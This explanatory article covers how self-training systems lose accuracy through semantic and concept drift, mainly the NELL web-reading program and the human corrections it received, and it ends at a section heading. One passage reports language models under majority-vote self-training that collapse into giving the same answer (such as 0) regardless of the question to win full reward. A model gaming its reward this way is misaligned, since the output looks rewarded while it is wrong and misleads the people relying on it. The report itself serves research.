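# How periodic human correction affects the accuracy of systems that teach themselves

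## How a system that teaches itself loses accuracy

An autonomous learner is a computer system that keeps changing what it knows or does from its own experience, with people stepping in only occasionally. Examples include systems that collect facts from text, detect malicious software or steer robots, and language models that write instructions for their own later use. These systems save labour because people do not have to prepare an example of everything the system learns. However, a mistake that the system accepts can become part of the material it learns from later. People therefore inspect many of these systems from time to time and correct the errors they find. How much accuracy this restores, and for how long, depends on where the errors came from and which part of the system people correct.

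### Self-training step by step

Most machine learning starts from examples that people have labelled. In self-training, which researchers also call bootstrapping, people supply only a handful of examples, and the system uses its own earlier conclusions as the rest. *Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010), a talk about the web-reading program NELL, illustrates the procedure with the category "city", one of the classes into which NELL sorts things.

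People start a program's list of cities with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino. The program searches a large body of text for phrases that occur around these names and finds "mayor of X" and "live in X". It then looks for other words that appear in place of X. It finds San Francisco and Austin, but also "denial", because English speakers say that someone lives in denial. The program has no definition of a city to check the word against, so it adds "denial" to the list. In the next round, it searches for phrases around everything on the list, including "denial", and finds "traits such as X", which fits no city. That phrase leads to "anxiety" and "selfishness". The program also adds Berlin in the same round, so the list keeps gaining real cities as it fills with character traits.

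*A Review on Semi-Supervised Relation Extraction* (2021) describes the usual safeguard in working systems, which is to add only conclusions with high confidence scores. But each score comes from the same examples and phrases as the conclusion itself. Once several bad phrases are in use, a word that fits all of them can outscore a real city that fits only one good phrase.

### Semantic drift and concept drift

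The slide of "city" towards states of mind is an example of semantic drift, the gradual change in a category's meaning as accepted errors lead the system to accept similar ones. Murphy and Curran, in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, credited the idea to 2007 work by Curran and colleagues. They wrote that drift can start when the system adds a word whose usual sense belongs in another category, or a phrase that doesn't restrict the words around it enough. Drift can also start from correct entries. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) gives the example of a list of women's first names. Iris and Rose belong on it, but they are also flowers, so the list can turn into a list of flowers.

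Gupta, Roth and Schütze (2018) warn in *Joint Bootstrapping Machines for High Confidence Relation Extraction* that one false member added in one round contaminates every later round. The evidence suggests that some additions do far more damage than others. In *Diagnosing and Minimizing Semantic Drift in Iterative Bootstrapping Extraction*, Li, He and colleagues studied a program that extracted pairs such as "dog, animal" from 326 million sentences and used the pairs it already held to interpret ambiguous sentences. Its precision, the share of extracted pairs that were correct, fell from above 90% in the first round to below 50% after five.

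Li and colleagues traced most of the drift to a small number of questionable early extractions. Some were errors, such as an entry for New York as a country, taken from a sentence that listed it among countries. Others were correct. For example, the program had an entry for chicken as an animal, which a human checker would have approved. The program used that entry to interpret a sentence about "food from animals such as pork, beef and chicken" as a list of animals, so it added pork and beef as animals too.

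Precision would probably have fallen somewhat even without feedback, because the program handled unambiguous sentences before harder ones. But drift errors grew from at most 30% of all errors in the first round to more than 80% after several rounds, which suggests feedback was the larger cause of the fall.

Semantic drift can compound because errors already in the store bring in new ones. Suppose a category holds ten wrong members, and every wrong member brings in one more each round. After five rounds there are 320. If ten unrelated errors arrived each round instead, and brought in no others, there would be 60. Errors in real categories do not double indefinitely, because similar words run out and the system's filters reject some of them. But an early error still does more damage than a late one, because it has more rounds in which to bring in others.

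Concept drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs because the world has changed since the system's training. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines it through the joint probability of the inputs $X$ and their correct labels $y$. Drift has occurred between time $t$ and time $t+w$ when

$$P_t(X, y) \neq P_{t+w}(X, y).$$

A system can lose accuracy because the mix of inputs it receives has changed or because the right answer for a given input has. A junk-mail filter that relies on the word "lottery" becomes less accurate when senders stop using the word, even though the filter itself has not changed. Such changes can be abrupt or gradual, and they can recur. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the example of public transport use, which changes between the working week and the weekend.

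Losses from concept drift can add up month after month, but earlier errors need not cause later ones. If the filter is not retrained, its mistakes in March do not produce the new wording in April. But senders may change their wording because the filter blocked the old wording, in which case the system's predictions alter the data it later receives. And if the filter trains on its own verdicts, the outdated ones become training examples, and concept drift leads to semantic drift.

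Deleting bad examples helps against semantic drift but does little against concept drift. In concept drift, the old examples were correct when people collected them, but the system lacks current ones.

### Why consistency is not enough

A system can search for contradictions without human help. If it lists "denial" as both a city and an emotion, and nothing can be both, one of the entries is wrong. The method Murphy and Curran tested builds many categories at the same time and discards any word or phrase that would be added to two of them in the same round.

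Checks of this kind find only errors that conflict with other information. When Li and colleagues tried them on their web pairs, mutual exclusion between categories found 16% of the wrong pairs, and a check on the type of thing each word named found 15%. Over 90% of the pairs the checks removed were wrong. In a Chinese collection, by contrast, mutual exclusion caught 84% of the wrong phrases but also removed about 60% of the correct ones.

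Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2015) observed in *Never-Ending Learning* that a learner can at best detect that it is internally consistent, never that it is correct. Refining the checks does not remove this limit. If the learner's predictions match what it reads, the predictions may be right, or the reading may be wrong in the same way. NELL, for example, had come to treat phrases ending in "layer" as positions in a sports team, so it accepted "defence layer" and "cloud layer". Each new phrase agreed with those already stored.

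Agreement between methods is informative when they judge independently. The 2010 talk by Mitchell and colleagues cited a theoretical result that if two methods judge the same thing from suitably independent evidence, their rate of disagreement limits how often either can be wrong. Suppose two methods are each right 90% of the time about whether a word is a city. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of words (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on 100% of words and are still wrong about 10%. Methods can therefore agree more often without being more accurate, and those that retrain on one shared store are likely to acquire the same errors.

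Language models, which are programs that generate text, provide a more extreme case. In one form of self-training, a model answers each problem many times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and every attempt that gave it is rewarded. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied this method to a language model for mathematics, with 32 attempts per problem. At its best, the trained model scored about twice as well as the original on unseen test problems, and on two of three training sets it matched a model trained on the true answers. On the third set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward for agreement rose sharply. The model had begun to end its responses with nearly the same answer whatever the question, which is the best possible strategy when the reward depends only on agreement.

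*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) records two responses from another model in this condition, one to a problem about a sugar solution and the other to a problem about a rotating wheel. Both times, the model's working contained the right result, but it gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case, in which agreement rose much faster than it did under training on true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

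Wrong self-made labels do not always do harm, however. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) followed test problems on which a model's most common answer was wrong. After training on majority votes, the most common answer became correct about three times as often as repeated sampling alone would explain. Reversing up to 30% of the true labels at random left the direction of training unchanged, but rewards that favoured one kind of response on every problem, such as confident ones, did measurably worse. Scattered errors tend to cancel out, while errors that push the same way each time, as "live in X" does, do not. Training on true answers still gave better results in the end.

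Researchers have built safeguards that monitor the votes for problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one that is triggered when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues had a simpler remedy for the collapse. They used a small set of problems, with known answers from outside the model, to decide when to stop training.

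### Four kinds of correction

People can supply outside information by labelling an item, editing or vetoing a rule, rolling the system back to an earlier state, or taking over while it acts.

Labelling means marking a single conclusion as right or wrong, for instance marking "denial is a city" as wrong. This takes little effort and gives the system a negative example to learn from, but the system may keep using the phrase that produced the error. In the most thorough version of this approach, the system trains on none of its own guesses until a person has checked them. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a program that marks the grammatical structure of medieval Latin. An expert corrects every analysis in each batch, and the developers then retrain the program from scratch on all the corrected material. The expert's workload grows with every sentence. The method also depends on that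 one person's consistency, so the project monitors whether their judgements shift over time.

A rule is a learned if-then statement, or a written instruction, that a system uses to draw further conclusions or choose actions. Rejecting one bad rule prevents all the errors it would have produced. In NELL's first year, people reviewed 565 learned rules and kept 486. One of the rejected rules was that every basketball team plays in the NBA, the North American professional league. NELL had found 35 cases that supported this rule and none that contradicted it, but a person could reject it just by knowing that other basketball leagues exist.

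Rollback deletes everything the system learned after a chosen point. It is quick because nobody has to find the errors one by one, and NELL's developers used it on badly damaged categories. But it also deletes what the system learned correctly after that point. Rollback can be more selective if the system records which item led to which. Li and colleagues' automatic method withdrew the conclusions that followed from a bad source, and kept an item like "chicken" while removing the misreadings it had caused. It raised the precision of the stored pairs from 43% to 89% but removed 6% of the correct ones.

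The remaining kind of correction, intervention, applies to systems that act, such as robots. A person takes control while the system is working, and the correction becomes training data. This can prevent damage and teach the system what to do in the situation its own behaviour created, but someone has to be watching at the time.

### Stored accuracy and new-output accuracy

Whether a correction has worked depends on how accuracy is measured. Stored accuracy is how much of everything the system currently holds is correct. New-output accuracy is how much of its latest output, whether conclusions or actions, is correct, and it shows how well the system now learns.

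Before anyone corrects a system, the accuracy of its latest additions can differ widely from the accuracy of everything it has stored. McIntosh and Curran ran a program called WMEB that built word lists for ten biomedical categories, starting from five hand-picked words in each and adding five per round. On average, 90.3% of the first 200 words were correct, but only 62.0% of words 801 to 1,000 were. The full lists of 1,000 words were 78.6% correct, almost 17 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the last 200 words.

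Deleting errors widens the gap between the accuracy of what a system has stored and the accuracy of its new conclusions. If a store holds 1,000 items and 710 are correct, its accuracy is 71%. If a person then deletes 184 of the 290 wrong items, 816 remain and stored accuracy rises to 87%. But the system has gained no correct items, and if its phrases and rules are also unchanged, its next conclusions will be no better than its last ones. If 60% of new items are correct, the next 200 lower stored accuracy to 82%, and another 200 lower it to 78%.

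Deletion can improve the learner if the system retrains on the cleaned store and drops the phrases that only the deleted items supported. The jump from 71% to 87% would be the same whether or not the learner improved, so someone must check a sample of new output before any of it is corrected.

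## NELL's first 66 learning cycles, with almost no correction

NELL, short for Never-Ending Language Learner, began reading the web at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010. During its first 66 learning cycles, its developers did not correct its stored conclusions. They intervened only to approve or reject the if-then rules it proposed, which took a few minutes every tenth cycle. They then checked samples of what it had learned, and the results provide a baseline for judging the effect of later corrections.

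Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, gave NELL the daily tasks of extracting more facts from the web and learning to read better than it had the day before. They relied on the web stating many facts several times in different words, so that a program that cannot interpret one sentence may find the same fact in another.

### How NELL accepted a fact

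The developers gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities, musicians and baked goods, and 55 relations, which link two things, such as a company and its chief executive. Each category and relation came with 10 to 15 correct examples. Each category also had five starter phrases, and each relation had five incorrect examples.

Four components looked for new facts. A phrase learner worked like the "city" program described earlier, using 2 billion sentences from 500 million web pages. A list reader searched the web for pages that mentioned several known members of a category, found the formatting that surrounded them, and extracted everything else on the page with the same formatting. A word-form classifier ignored context and classified a phrase by its words, capital letters and endings. For example, it learned that a name ending in "peak" is probably a mountain. The classifier assessed only candidates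 that other components had proposed, in categories with at least 100 accepted members.

The fourth component, a rule learner, ran every tenth cycle and looked for regularities among the stored relations. One of its rules was that an athlete who plays for a team also plays in that team's league.

The components gave each candidate fact a confidence score, and a program called the Knowledge Integrator decided which candidates to promote to beliefs. A candidate needed either a score above 0.9 from one component or lower scores from at least two. The phrase learner calculated its score as

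$$1 - 0.5^c,$$

where $c$ is the number of accepted phrases that had led to the candidate. Three phrases gave a score of 0.875 and four gave 0.938, so four phrases were enough without support from another component. The list reader used the same formula but counted page formats instead of phrases. The developers chose this formula as a rule of thumb. It gives every phrase equal weight, so four poor phrases count for as much as four good ones.

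After each round of promotions, NELL retrained its components on the enlarged set of beliefs. It never demoted a belief, so a mistaken one stayed in the set and kept serving as a training example, even if NELL later found evidence against it.

### How the categories restrained one another

NELL could not remove errors, so it relied on preventing them. It did this mainly by learning all its categories and relations together and using each to restrict the others, which its developers called coupling.

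One form of coupling was mutual exclusion. The developers declared most pairs of categories incompatible, and the Knowledge Integrator did not promote a candidate that already belonged to an incompatible category. The phrase learner applied a looser test, because web text is noisy and many words have several meanings. It kept only candidates that occurred at least ten times as often with the category's own phrases as with those of incompatible categories.

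The other form was type checking. A relation such as "athlete plays sport" requires an athlete and a sport, so NELL rejected a pair unless each item was at least a candidate for the right category.

*Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlson, 2010), a doctoral thesis by the project's lead author, shows how exclusion works on the category "country". Without exclusion, a phrase learner that started from 15 countries chose "war with X", "ambassador to X", "war in X", "occupation of X" and "invasion of X", which led it to accept planet Earth, North Africa and the city of Freetown as countries. When the program discarded phrases that often occurred with members of incompatible categories, it chose phrases such as "nations like X" and "countries other than X".

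Carlson also ran the list reader for ten cycles on 44 categories, with and without coupling. Average precision was 78% with coupling and 59% without it, but the coupled version accepted far fewer entries, an average of 271 per category against 976. When Carlson compared the two versions at the point where they had found equal numbers of correct entries, average precision was 78% with coupling and 76% without it, not a significant difference. Coupling seems to have helped mainly by making the list reader stop accepting entries sooner. For example, it accepted 1,000 "countries" without coupling, of which 37% were correct, and 130 with coupling, of which 97% were correct.

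Requiring two components to agree improved precision more clearly. The phrase learner and the list reader tend to make different mistakes. The phrase learner may accept pollution as a city after processing a sentence about "problems that affect cities, such as pollution". The list reader may rely on formatting so common that it extracts every list item on a page. When Carlson accepted only entries that both had found, average precision was 92%, compared with 82% for the list reader alone at the same number of correct entries. In a separate comparison, average precision was 91% when both had to agree and 85% for the phrase learner alone.

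This strict version produced only 9,463 facts, so for the 2010 run the developers let a single confident component promote a fact on its own. About 43% of NELL's beliefs entered this way.

Exclusion also requires a suitable incompatible category or relation. NELL accepted languages as ethnic groups because it had no category for languages. It accepted many cities as state capitals because no incompatible relation supplied examples of cities that were not capitals. Exclusion could also preserve mistakes, because beliefs were permanent and NELL could not promote a wrongly categorized word to the right category if the two categories were incompatible.

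### Precision over 67 days

NELL completed its first 66 cycles in 67 days and promoted 242,453 beliefs, 95% of them about categories and the rest about relations. Carlson and colleagues divided the run into three periods of 22 cycles and drew 100 beliefs at random from each. Several judges marked each belief right or wrong and discussed their disagreements. The judges counted a fact as correct if it had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach, which slightly favours NELL.

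| Cycles | Beliefs promoted | Precision in the sample | 95% margin of error | Wrong beliefs implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | ±6 points | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | ±9 points | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | ±10 points | about 32,700 |

The margins follow from the size of the samples. If a share $p$ of $n$ sampled beliefs is correct, the standard error is

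$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the 95% margin is about twice that. For the last period, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.43 / 100}$, or about 5 percentage points.

Sampling error cannot explain the whole decline. Precision fell by 33 points between the first and last periods, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The 14-point fall from 71% to 57% is less certain. Its margin of error is about 13 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from 1 to 27 points.

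These percentages describe new-output accuracy, because each sample contains only beliefs from its own period. NELL had deleted nothing, so its stored accuracy at the end was the average of the three figures, weighted by the number of promotions:

$$\frac{0.90 \times 88{,}502 + 0.71 \times 77{,}835 + 0.57 \times 76{,}116}{242{,}453} \approx 0.74.$$

The 74% accuracy of NELL's stored beliefs has a margin of error of about 5 points. The more accurate early beliefs kept it well above the 57% accuracy of the latest ones. By then, NELL was still adding roughly 43,000 correct beliefs per period, but also almost 33,000 wrong ones.

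### A decline concentrated in a few categories

NELL stayed accurate on some categories and relations. Carlson and colleagues also picked seven categories and seven relations at random from those with at least ten promoted beliefs, and judged 25 beliefs from each period for each. In the last period, nine of the 14 were more than 90% accurate. Record labels scored 100% throughout, and scientists scored 96% in the first period and 100% in the other two. Cities fell from 92% to 80% and then recovered to 96%, but with samples this small, the dip may be due to chance.

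The category for card games did far worse, with precision falling from 40% in the first period to 20% in the second and zero in the third. The sample was small, but the true figure for the last period was still probably below about 11%. NELL extracted entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" from the large amount of online casino spam on the web. Carlson noted that NELL first added other forms of gambling to the category, such as American roulette and slot machines, and then filled it with fragments of casino advertising.

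As the card games category became less accurate, it also grew faster. NELL promoted 584 entries to it in the first period, 552 in the second and 2,472 in the third. Over the same periods, promotions to the city category fell from 4,311 to 1,002. An accurate category may grow more slowly as it runs out of common members, but one that accepts advertising fragments has an almost unlimited supply. NELL's overall precision can fall even if most of its categories remain accurate, because the inaccurate ones contribute a growing share of new beliefs.

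Across the seven sampled categories, average precision, weighted by each category's number of promotions, fell from 92% in the first period to 58% in the last. Without card games, it fell from 95% to 86% and then rose to 94%, so card games accounted for nearly all of the group's decline between the first and last periods. Across NELL as a whole, however, card games account for less than a tenth of the wrong beliefs implied for the last period, so other categories must also have gone badly wrong.

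A review after 100 cycles found a similar concentration of errors. A collaborator of Carlson's looked through 320,892 category entries and marked 5,762 as errors. The reviewer rejected another 76,146 without judging them individually, because their categories had become untrustworthy after a certain point. Some of those entries were probably correct.

Precision also varied among relations. It was 28%, 44% and 20% for the relation linking a product to its type, where NELL made errors such as listing Microsoft Office as a kind of PC. The developers suspected that the type check was too loose, because it allowed almost any item as a product type. Precision for trophies won by teams fell from 88% to 72% and then 44%, while relations linking coaches and athletes to their teams stayed at 100%.

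### From cookies to encryption technology

The baked goods category shows how an error could get past these defences. The error began with the correct belief that cookies are baked goods. Cookies are also small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, and web pages often mention whether cookies are enabled in a browser. The phrase learner therefore accepted "X are enabled in" as indicating baked goods.

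NELL then used the phrase to propose "persistent cookies", a type of browser file, as a baked good. A candidate found through only one phrase scores 0.5, too low for promotion without support from another component. But the word-form classifier had learned from real baked goods that phrases ending in "cookies" belong in the category, so it classified "persistent cookies" as a baked good too. Because two components now supported the candidate, the Knowledge Integrator promoted it.

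The promotion rule relied on two components rarely making the same mistake. One component used the surrounding words and the other used the phrase itself, but both had learned from the same entry, "cookies", and neither could distinguish its two meanings. Carlson and colleagues acknowledged that the two components' errors were correlated to some degree.

The order in which the components worked probably made this worse. The classifier judged only candidates that other components had proposed, and a phrase learned from browser cookies is likely to lead to more phrases that contain the word "cookies". The classifier was therefore most likely to be wrong about the candidates it received.

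Mutual exclusion did not help either, because NELL had no general category for web technology to which it could assign "persistent cookies" instead. Once promoted, the entry became a training example for both components that had accepted it.

In cycle 23, according to Carlson, NELL promoted "cookie information", "tracking cookies" and "encryption technology" as baked goods, and many more technology terms followed. "Encryption technology" does not contain the word "cookie", so the error had spread beyond the ambiguous word that started it. According to a *New York Times* report reposted on the blog Moral Machines (2010), NELL had read "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it read "I deleted my files", it classified files as probably baked goods too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, called the result an "avalanche of mistakes" and later corrected the category by hand.

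Similar errors occurred in other categories. In cycle 6, NELL promoted "nut recipes" and "fruit recipes" as fruits. From these mistakes, the word-form classifier learned that names of fruits end in "recipes", and it then endorsed "strawberry recipes" and "avocado recipes". In the cookie example, it had learned from correct entries.

Later work tried to measure such shared errors without human labels. Platanios (2014) showed in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* that, under certain assumptions, developers can estimate each classifier's accuracy from how often several classifiers agree, even when their errors are related. On two real data sets, the estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. Developers could use such an estimate to spot an unreliable classifier, but not to identify "persistent cookies" as one of its mistakes.

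### Harder facts or inherited errors

Carlson and colleagues gave two reasons for the decline. NELL found the easiest facts first, so later cycles needed more accurate components to maintain the same precision. NELL also made mistakes that led it to make more mistakes, which causes semantic drift.

The spread of technology terms among baked goods shows that some errors led to others, but not how often this happened. Some errors had few consequences. In cycle 58, the list reader promoted many fragments of web-page code as actors, but learning in that category did not deteriorate afterwards. NELL may have learned little from these fragments because they seldom occur in ordinary sentences.

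The evidence that harder facts lowered accuracy is also incomplete. NELL promoted far fewer cities in the last period than in the first, which suggests that it was running out of easy ones, but 96% of the cities it promoted in the last period were correct. Only 40% of the card games it promoted in the first period were correct, so that category must have been difficult from the beginning or gone wrong very early.

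Either inherited errors or harder facts could explain the overall figures. If NELL had kept its initial error rate of 10%, it would have made about 15,000 fewer errors in the second period and 25,000 fewer in the third. Inherited errors could explain all of these extra errors if each wrong belief already stored led to about 1.7 more in the second period and 0.8 more in the third. Harder facts could also explain them all if the error rate on the remaining facts was about three times the initial rate in the second period and four times in the third. The two causes could also have reinforced each other, since components that had learned from mistakes would do worst on difficult cases.

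In the study of web pairs described earlier, Li and colleagues could separate drift errors from others because they traced each new pair to the stored pairs that had led to it. NELL also recorded the evidence for each belief, but Carlson and colleagues did not use that record to count how many errors came from earlier ones. Their 2010 experiment had only one run, and the errors stayed in it. A direct test would have been to copy NELL after cycle 44, remove the wrong beliefs from one copy, retrain it, and run both copies for another 22 cycles. Any difference in the precision of their new beliefs would have shown how much the earlier errors mattered.

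## NELL after people began checking it every two weeks

By the middle of 2010, NELL was accurate on about three quarters of its categories and relations and much less accurate on the rest. Carlson and colleagues had planned for a person to spend 10 to 15 minutes a day keeping the program on track. From cycle 100 on, people corrected its beliefs as well as reviewing its rules. The *New York Times* extract on Moral Machines dates the change to June and reports that people checked NELL every two weeks.

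The team checked NELL after every tenth cycle. NELL had completed 160 cycles by 18 October, so if the first check took place in June, the actual interval was closer to three weeks.

### Five minutes for each category or relation

Mitchell and colleagues described the routine in October 2010. At cycle 100, NELL had 182 predicates, their term for both categories and relations, and a reviewer spent five minutes on each. Three quarters of the predicates needed minor corrections or none, and the team estimated the precision of these at 90% to 100%. The other 45 needed major correction because their recent additions were far less accurate.

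When a predicate had gone wrong, the reviewer rolled it back by choosing a cycle, *k*, and deleting everything NELL had added to it after that cycle. The reviewer also labelled some of the wrong entries as negative examples for NELL's components to learn from.

The emotions category shows how a person could choose *k* so quickly. By cycle 100 it held 2,636 entries, too many to read in five minutes, but the order in which NELL had added them made the problem obvious. The earliest entries included shame, guilt and regret, while the latest included "policy relevance", "practical assistance" and "change". The phrases NELL searched for had deteriorated in the same way, from "tears of X" and "heart filled with X" to "big vote of X" and "browser with JavaScript X". A reviewer only had to find roughly where the entries went from good to bad. A rollback would also have deleted some correct late entries,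 such as "fierce joy" and "mild bitterness".

The improvement from rollback alone might not have lasted. Because NELL retrained on its stored beliefs, returning a category to its state at cycle *k* also restored much of the learner that had gone wrong after that cycle, and it would be learning from the same web pages. The negative examples added information that NELL had lacked the first time. Once a reviewer had marked "policy relevance" as wrong, the phrases that led to it should have counted as less reliable evidence.

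### The hours behind a five-minute check

Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, an article on the university's website, describes the team as spending "a few minutes" on corrections every two weeks. That is true of one predicate but not of a whole pass. The number of predicates also grew quickly, to 490 by October 2010, because the developers kept adding new ones. At five minutes each, one pass would have taken

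$$182 \times 5 = 910 \text{ minutes} \approx 15 \text{ hours}$$

at cycle 100 and

$$490 \times 5 = 2{,}450 \text{ minutes} \approx 41 \text{ hours}$$

in October. These totals are arithmetic, not figures the team reported, and reviewers may have hurried through the predicates that were doing well. Spread over two weeks, they come to about 65 minutes a day at first and almost three hours a day by October, against the 10 to 15 minutes in the original plan.

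In *Thoughts on Watson?*, an online discussion that Danforth (2011) opened, NELL developer Bryan Kisiel confirmed that the work had become too much. He wrote that one person had been reviewing ten cycles' worth of learning at a time, and that the workload had led the team to rush to build a new system for giving feedback. They could no longer monitor everything NELL learned, so they wanted the program to identify where it needed help.

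Kisiel also explained why some corrections took more thought than others. A simple "right" or "wrong" worked well for a category, but NELL learned much more about a relation if the reviewer also gave the reason. For example, when NELL proposed that a screwdriver is a type of pest, the useful correction was that a screwdriver is not an animal. The belief that rabbits are pests was harder to correct. Most people would accept it, but NELL was using "pests" to mean insects, so the team had to find a new way to mark a belief as wrong only in certain contexts.

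The developers later reduced their checking to five minutes a day so that NELL would not depend on their being available, according to *Autonomously Reviewing and Validating the Knowledge Base of a Never-Ending Learning System* (Pedro, Appel and Hruschka, 2013). At the original pace, that was enough time to check one predicate a day. NELL had 607 predicates by late 2014, so checking them all once at that rate would have taken about 20 months.

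### Approving and rejecting rules

Reviewing rules took far less time, only a few minutes per batch. Carlson and colleagues reported that the rule learner produced an average of 66.5 new rules per run during the first 66 cycles, and that the reviewers approved 92% of them. Mitchell and colleagues reported that the reviewers had approved 486 of 565 rules, or 86%, by cycle 120.

The difference between the two percentages suggests that later rules were worse. Six runs at 66.5 rules each make about 400 rules, of which the reviewers would have approved about 367. That leaves roughly 166 rules from the later runs, of which they would have approved about 119, or 72%. This is an estimate from rounded figures, but a fall is plausible because NELL derived its rules from beliefs that had become less accurate.

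NELL's own scores did not separate good rules from bad ones. It gave a probability of 0.94 to the rule that every basketball team plays in the NBA, which the reviewers rejected, and 0.93 to the rule that an athlete plays the same sport as their team, which the reviewers accepted.

Some of the other rejected rules built on confusions already in NELL's knowledge base. One rule was that a city is the capital of its state if the state plays in the NBA. This makes sense only if NELL had confused states with the teams that share their names, such as Utah, yet the rule had 16 supporting cases and only two against. Another rule was that every university is a basketball team. It had 246 supporting cases, 124 against, and 3,063 that NELL's existing beliefs did not settle. All the approved rules together had added 3,948 beliefs by cycle 120, so this one bad rule could have added more than three-quarters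 as many.

However, reviewing rules could do little to stop NELL's overall decline, because rules produced so few of its beliefs. In the first 66 cycles, the rule learner was the sole source of 1,914 promoted beliefs, less than 1% of the total. Most errors came from phrases and page formats, which nobody approved in advance. By October 2010, NELL had more than 40,000 text phrases, too many for anyone to read. Carlson and colleagues proposed that NELL should submit selected phrases for human review, such as "X are enabled in", which had led it to classify browser cookies as baked goods. A person could judge such a phrase in seconds and prevent many errors at once.

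### Putting NELL's questions to the public

In *Collective Intelligence as a Source for Machine Learning Self-Supervision*, Pedro and Hruschka (2012) tried to have strangers review NELL's rules. Their program took the 10% of rules that most affected NELL's beliefs, turned each into a question, and posted it on Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer website. It then classified each reply as yes or no and combined the replies into a verdict.

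The program could not interpret every reply. One question was whether an athlete whose coach coaches a certain team must play for that team. One reply was "No, not unless you postulate that coach z coaches team y exclusively". The program discarded this precise and correct objection as too complicated. When Pedro and Hruschka added a request to answer yes or no, the program could use more of the replies.

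The public's verdicts matched those of NELL's developers between 54% and 66% of the time, depending on how the question was asked and whether the program combined the answers. Combining them lowered agreement, from 66% to 60% for the yes-or-no questions. On the usual definitions, the precision and recall that Pedro and Hruschka published imply that the developers accepted roughly 60% to 70% of the rules tested, so a program that approved every rule would have agreed with them about as often as the public did.

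The public and the developers disagreed partly because the public applied a stricter standard. The developers accepted the rule that a team in the NHL, the North American ice hockey league, plays hockey. Users objected that NHL could also stand for New Hampshire Lacrosse. They were right that the rule had exceptions, but NELL would have lost a useful rule by following their advice.

The public found simple facts easier to check than general rules. In the 2013 study, Pedro and colleagues used a program called Prophet to find pairs of beliefs that seemed to conflict, such as Barry Zito playing baseball and Barry Zito playing in the NFL, an American football league. They asked Yahoo! Answers users about both beliefs in each of 82 pairs. The users identified at least one wrong belief in 39 pairs and approved both beliefs in 40, and three pairs remained unresolved. This took 602 answers, or about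 15 for every pair found to contain an error.

Many of the pairs that users approved involved a name with two meanings. For example, users agreed that Manchester United plays basketball and that Manchester United won the Champions League, a football trophy. Both answers were defensible because the name has belonged to both a basketball team and a football club. But NELL had stored the two as one team, and users could not correct that by judging each belief separately as true or false.

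### The recovery to 87%

Mitchell's October 2010 slides give four estimates of the precision of everything NELL had stored: 0.90, 0.75, 0.71 and 0.87. In order, these match the labels on the time axis, which are January, March, July and October. Two other figures support the match. Carlson and colleagues had estimated 74% in late March, and The Kurzweil Library's *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* (2010), an excerpt from the *New York Times* report, gives 87% for 390,000 facts on 5 October. A March 2011 version of the slides moves the last label to November, but the newspaper had published the 87% figure before then.

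If people began correcting NELL in June, its precision before they started may have been lower than the July estimate, or that estimate may describe the store before the first deletions took effect. The rest of this calculation assumes that precision was 71% before the clean-up.

Deletion alone could have produced the entire rise. In the review Carlson described, which came after 100 cycles, a collaborator rejected 81,908 of 320,892 category entries. If 71% of the original entries were correct, about 93,000 were wrong. Deleting the rejected entries would have raised precision to 95% if all of them were wrong, and to 87% if only about three quarters were.

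NELL kept adding beliefs after the first clean-up, which left it with about 239,000. By early October it held 390,000, and 87% of them were correct. Even if all the beliefs that survived the clean-up were correct, about 100,000 of the 151,000 added since then, or 66%, must also have been correct. The true share was probably higher, since some of the surviving beliefs must have been wrong. Before the corrections began, only 57% of NELL's newest beliefs were correct.

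That comparison still does not prove that NELL had become a better learner. The 151,000 additions are those that remained after people had removed some of the errors in several further checks. Many also came from predicates that the developers had introduced since cycle 100, and NELL finds the easiest facts for a new predicate first. An uncorrected copy of NELL with the same new predicates would have separated these effects, but the team did not run one.

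The share of predicates that needed heavy correction also indicates whether the routine was fixing the causes of errors or only removing the errors. The table combines Mitchell and colleagues' earlier figures with their March 2011 update. The hours are again calculated at five minutes per predicate.

| | Cycle 100, mid-2010 | Cycle 160, October 2010 | Cycle 216, March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates | 182 | 490 | 544 |
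| Predicates needing heavy correction | 25% | 25–35% | 25% |
| Number this implies | 45 | about 120–170 | about 136 |
| Beliefs stored | over 320,000 | 440,000 | 533,000 |
| Precision of the store | 71% (July) | 87% | about 85% |
| Hours for one full pass | 15 | 41 | 45 |

After more than 100 cycles of regular correction, a quarter of predicates still needed heavy repairs. Some of these were new, so the original 45 may well have improved. But if five minutes of rollback and labelling usually fixed a predicate permanently, the share needing heavy repairs should have fallen, unless the new predicates were much worse than the old ones.

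Precision also stopped rising. Between October and March, NELL gained 93,000 beliefs, and the two precision estimates imply that about 76% of the net gain was correct. An error of two points in either estimate would change this figure by about ten points. If 76% is roughly right, NELL was still adding beliefs less accurate than those it already held, even with people checking them.

NELL was also growing more slowly, gaining about 1,700 beliefs per cycle, compared with 3,700 during the first 66 cycles. The forecast in the Carnegie Mellon article was a million beliefs by January 2011, but in March NELL had little more than half that. Rollbacks probably contributed to the slowdown, though NELL was also running out of common facts in its older categories.

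### A burst of feedback and its effect on the learner

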